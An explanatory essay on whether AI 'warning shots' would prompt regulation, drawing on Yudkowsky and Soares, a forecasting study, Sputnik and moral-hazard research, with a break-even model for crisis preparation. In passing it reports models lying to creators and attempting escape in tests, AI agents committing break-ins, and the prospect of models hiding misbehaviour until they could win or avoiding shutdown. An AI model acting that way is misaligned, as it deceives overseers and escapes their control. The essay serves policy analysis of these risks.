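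Suppose each generation of models before the one that could defeat humanity has an independent 20 per cent chance of causing a serious but survivable crisis. With four such generations, the chance of at least one crisis is about 59 per cent (1 − 0.8⁴), but it falls to 20 per cent if progress is so fast that there is only one. The true figures could be lower, because a capable model that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it could win.

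Yudkowsky and Soares think preparation can still be useful. They point out that some American officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and used the attacks to do it, although Iraq was largely unrelated to them. Politicians might use a minor AI disaster to ban superintelligence in the same way, but only if enough people in government already wanted a ban. Wilkinson and colleagues reason similarly, though the Iraq precedent is less comfortable than theirs. But Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to act on the evidence they already have and treat any later warning as a bonus.

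### Incidents that people explain away

Critics on AI safety forums argue that an incident becomes a warning only if people decide to treat it as one. Nothing terrible has happened yet in a near miss, so one person may see a narrow escape and another proof that the safeguards work. People have drawn both lessons from the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War.

The cause of a disaster can be unclear even when many people die. One campaigner for a pause in AI development imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and lawyers look for whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has accepted a different explanation or lost interest.

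According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people have been explaining warnings away for years. Around 2010, some people argued that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. By August 2025 models had done both in tests, and the response was "a collective shrug". People pointed out that the behaviour was rare, that the tests were contrived, and that the models might only have been playing a role. Yudkowsky and Soares expected that slightly more serious attempts wouldn't be news either. That prediction did badly in 2026, when break-ins by AI agents led to inquiries, pauses in training and new bills, though no binding rules had followed by December.

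Yudkowsky and Soares's best evidence comes from COVID-19. Before the pandemic, some experts worried about accidents in laboratories, especially those doing "gain-of-function" research, which makes viruses deadlier or more infectious. Researchers still disagree about whether a laboratory accident started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance that one had killed millions of people should have been enough to ban the riskiest work. But in August 2025 such research continued largely without restriction worldwide, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. They suspect the pandemic may even have made reform harder by making the subject more political.

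After Chernobyl, by contrast, Soviet experts explained the accident and the two conventions followed, both within months. The two cases suggest that governments should prepare to investigate as well as to respond, though two cases are too few to show that a clear cause produces better rules. Governments could store records from AI systems, agree on who may examine them, and write down in advance which findings would make them act. A minister who has already said that an event would justify a pause will find it harder to dismiss that event if it happens.

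### How far would sceptics move?

Campaigners sometimes claim that people who doubt that AI threatens humanity's existence would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent, even after a series of worsening disasters.

The figure comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study that *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes. In April and May 2023, the researchers brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, and the other two were experts. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

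The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The initial median was 0.10 per cent among the sceptics and 25 per cent in the concerned group. The participants then said what their estimate would be if certain events happened by 2030. They spent about ten minutes on most of these questions and about an hour on a few.

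| Event by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics' median estimate | Concerned group's median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One warning shot | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 32% |
| Escalating warning shots | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 37% |
| Escalating warning shots | 1 hour | 1.3% | 17% |
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1 hour | 1.0% | 25% |

The sceptics gave the figure of 0.25 per cent for a single warning shot. For "escalating warning shots", meaning two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people, they gave 0.32 per cent after ten minutes' thought and 1.3 per cent after an hour. The last figure is 13 times their starting estimate, so it is misleading to say that they would barely change their minds, although it is still far below the concerned group's estimate.

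The concerned group's answers are harder to interpret. Escalating disasters raised the group's median estimate in the short version and lowered it in the long one. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants were imagining what else would be true in a world where the event happened. A disaster could then raise the estimate because AI had proved dangerous, or lower it because governments would react. The groups were also so small that one person's answer could set the median.

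The study doesn't measure support for regulation. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1 per cent chance that AI would kill 60 per cent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 per cent chance. Someone whose estimate rose from 0.10 to 1.3 per cent might therefore support strict laws. The participants were also forecasters and researchers, and ministers facing frightened voters might respond differently.

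The sceptics would also react almost as strongly to the testers' finding as to two deadly disasters. They said repeatedly that real demonstrations persuaded them more than theoretical arguments. Good tests might therefore have some of the effect people expect from a warning shot, without any deaths.

### The Sputnik problem

Even a shock that everyone notices can make the danger worse. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. This frightened many Americans because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Within a year, Congress had created NASA and passed a law that put large sums into education, especially in science, mathematics and foreign languages.

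The Gaither Committee's proposals were ready at the right moment. President Eisenhower had asked the committee in the spring of 1957 to study shelters against nuclear fallout, and it reported in November, a month after Sputnik. It called for about $44 billion over five years for missiles and other defences as well as shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of this, but parts of the report leaked and added to fears of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. John F. Kennedy campaigned on that gap in 1960, although the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles at the time. By 1967 the United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

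Sputnik also led to some restraint. The United Nations set up a committee on the peaceful uses of space in 1958, and a 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit. But the treaty came almost ten years after Sputnik, whereas the race began within months.

How leaders respond to an AI shock will depend partly on whether they conclude that the technology is dangerous or that a rival is ahead. After DeepSeek released R1, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". People were alarmed by how close a Chinese company had come to the leading American companies, though the model had harmed nobody. An accident at an American company might lead to calls for caution, but a Chinese cyber attack using AI could easily persuade Washington to build stronger systems faster.

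This is a good objection to counting on a crisis, but it also gives governments a reason to prepare. One government can speed up a race on its own by spending more, while restraint usually requires several governments to agree on terms, which takes longer. Having a draft agreement ready therefore helps restraint more than having a spending plan ready helps racing. The Gaither report shows the limit of this argument, because defence ministries and their suppliers also write proposals and can pay people to keep those proposals up to date.

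### Does planning for harm weaken prevention?

Crisis preparation competes with prevention for the same few specialists, most of whom Leicht would move to crisis work. It might also make prevention seem less urgent. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that people will treat each alarm as a reason to wait for the next one, and a legislator who hears that the government has a plan may feel free to postpone an unpopular law. Some campaigners also say that people whose plans depend on a disaster can end up half hoping for one.

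Nobody seems to have measured this effect for AI, but researchers have looked for it in other fields.

The best-known version of this claim comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had made drivers take more risks, enough to cancel out the lives saved. A 2003 study of seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that the laws saved lives, with no significant sign that drivers became more reckless.

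Climate researchers have a similar worry about spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. If people think this emergency measure will save them, they may do less to cut emissions. Christine Merk and colleagues tested this in a 2016 experiment with more than 650 people. Those who learned about the particles did more to offset emissions than those who didn't, apparently because they found the measure threatening. A public plan for shutting down data centres could have the same effect by making the danger seem real.

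In a laboratory game that Talbot Andrews and colleagues described in 2022, some players were citizens who could pay to reduce a climate risk, and one was a policymaker who could also use geoengineering. The citizens kept paying when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers often held back from using it because they feared that citizens would stop paying for prevention, and this left everyone worse off.

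Wildfires are a less reassuring case. The economists Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower found that in the riskiest parts of the United States, the expected cost to governments of defending a home from fire can exceed 20 per cent of its value. The owner pays little of this, so owners and local councils have less reason to build elsewhere. AI companies would likewise have less reason to prevent crises if taxpayers paid for all the response teams, so governments could charge each company for the teams according to the risks it creates.

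Elections may also lead politicians to neglect both prevention and preparation, because help after a disaster wins more votes than either. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet the researchers estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

None of these studies shows what would happen to treaty talks if half the diplomats switched to planning for a crisis. The studies look at drivers and homeowners responding to their own risks, whereas diplomats work on what their ministers tell them to. The evidence does suggest that people don't automatically relax their precautions when they hear of an emergency plan, and that they are more likely to do so when someone else pays for the response.

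Preparing for a crisis also competes less with prevention when the same work serves both. The "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher propose would work equally well under an early treaty or a law passed after a disaster, and could also help against terrorism. They also want researchers to study how companies and governments should limit the immediate harm in an AI emergency and learn the right lessons from it.

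Some preparations are much more useful for prevention than others:

| Preparation | Value if no crisis comes |
|---|---|
| Tests by AI safety institutes | High, because they can find a danger before release |
| Tracking AI chips | High, because an early agreement would need it too |
| A draft treaty | Fairly high, if negotiators are willing to use it |
| Drills for stopping AI agents | Moderate, because they expose weak safeguards |
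| International response teams | Low, apart from the training |
| Emergency powers | Low, unless the threat of them makes companies more careful |

### How much prevention is it worth losing?

A simple model can show when preparation is worthwhile even if it does weaken prevention. It counts two routes to good rules for AI, one through a proactive agreement and the other through a crisis that people survive. It uses four probabilities:

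- *a* is the chance of a proactive agreement if nobody prepares for a crisis.
- *p* is the chance of a survivable crisis if there is no such agreement.
- *q*₀ is the chance of good rules after that crisis without preparation.
- *q*₁ is the chance of good rules after it with preparation.

Without preparation, the chance of good rules is *a* + (1 − *a*)*pq*₀. Suppose that preparing lowers the chance of early agreement by *d*. The chance of good rules is then (*a* − *d*) + (1 − *a* + *d*)*pq*₁. Ignoring what preparation costs, it pays if

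*d* < (1 − *a*)*p*(*q*₁ − *q*₀) ÷ (1 − *pq*₁).

Take *a* = 0.1, *p* = 0.3, *q*₀ = 0.2 and *q*₁ = 0.35. These numbers are invented. The break-even loss is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.15 ÷ 0.895, or about 4.5 percentage points. The other rows of this table each change one number:

| Assumption | Break-even loss in the chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 4.5 points |
| Early agreement is likelier (*a* = 0.5) | 2.5 points |
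| A survivable crisis is very unlikely (*p* = 0.05) | 0.7 points |
| A survivable crisis is likely (*p* = 0.6) | 10.3 points |
| Preparation helps only a little (*q*₁ = 0.25) | 1.5 points |
| Preparation makes the rules worse (*q*₁ = 0.15) | None |

The likelihood of early agreement matters more than the first two rows suggest. Preparation can reduce a 10 per cent chance of agreement by nearly half and still break even, but it can reduce a 50 per cent chance by only a twentieth. If the chance is 10 per cent and a survivable crisis is likely, preparing would be worthwhile even if it ruled out early agreement entirely.

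The model also helps show where people disagree. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the first grave crisis, *p* is close to zero and planning for the aftermath achieves very little. If people explain disasters away, *q*₀ and *q*₁ are both low, so the gap between them is probably small. A government that expects a crisis to spur a race, as Sputnik did, should worry that its plans will help the people who want to race, which could put *q*₁ below *q*₀.

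The model values good rules adopted after a crisis as highly as good rules adopted before one, although many people may have died in between. If the later rules are worth only half as much, the break-even loss in the first row falls from 4.5 points to about 2.1. The model also assumes that preparation can't make a crisis more survivable, which is the purpose of an emergency response. If preparing also raised *p* from 0.3 to 0.35, the break-even loss would rise to about 6.4 points. Finally, the model counts a future in which AI needs no new rules as a failure, which makes losing an agreement look worse than it is.

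Nobody knows these probabilities to within a few points, so a government can't rely on the model to decide what to do. It's more useful for checking a particular proposal. Suppose a ministry moves half its treaty specialists to crisis work, and the chance of agreement falls in proportion, from 10 to 5 per cent. With the starting numbers, that 5-point loss is slightly too large. Moving a third of them would reduce the chance by about 3.3 points, which is acceptable if the smaller team can prepare just as well. In practice the loss would probably be much smaller in both cases, because the chance of agreement depends far more on the leaders in Washington and Beijing than on how many specialists one ministry assigns to it. If the ministry spent the time on tracking chips instead, it might make an agreement more likely, in which case *d* would be negative.
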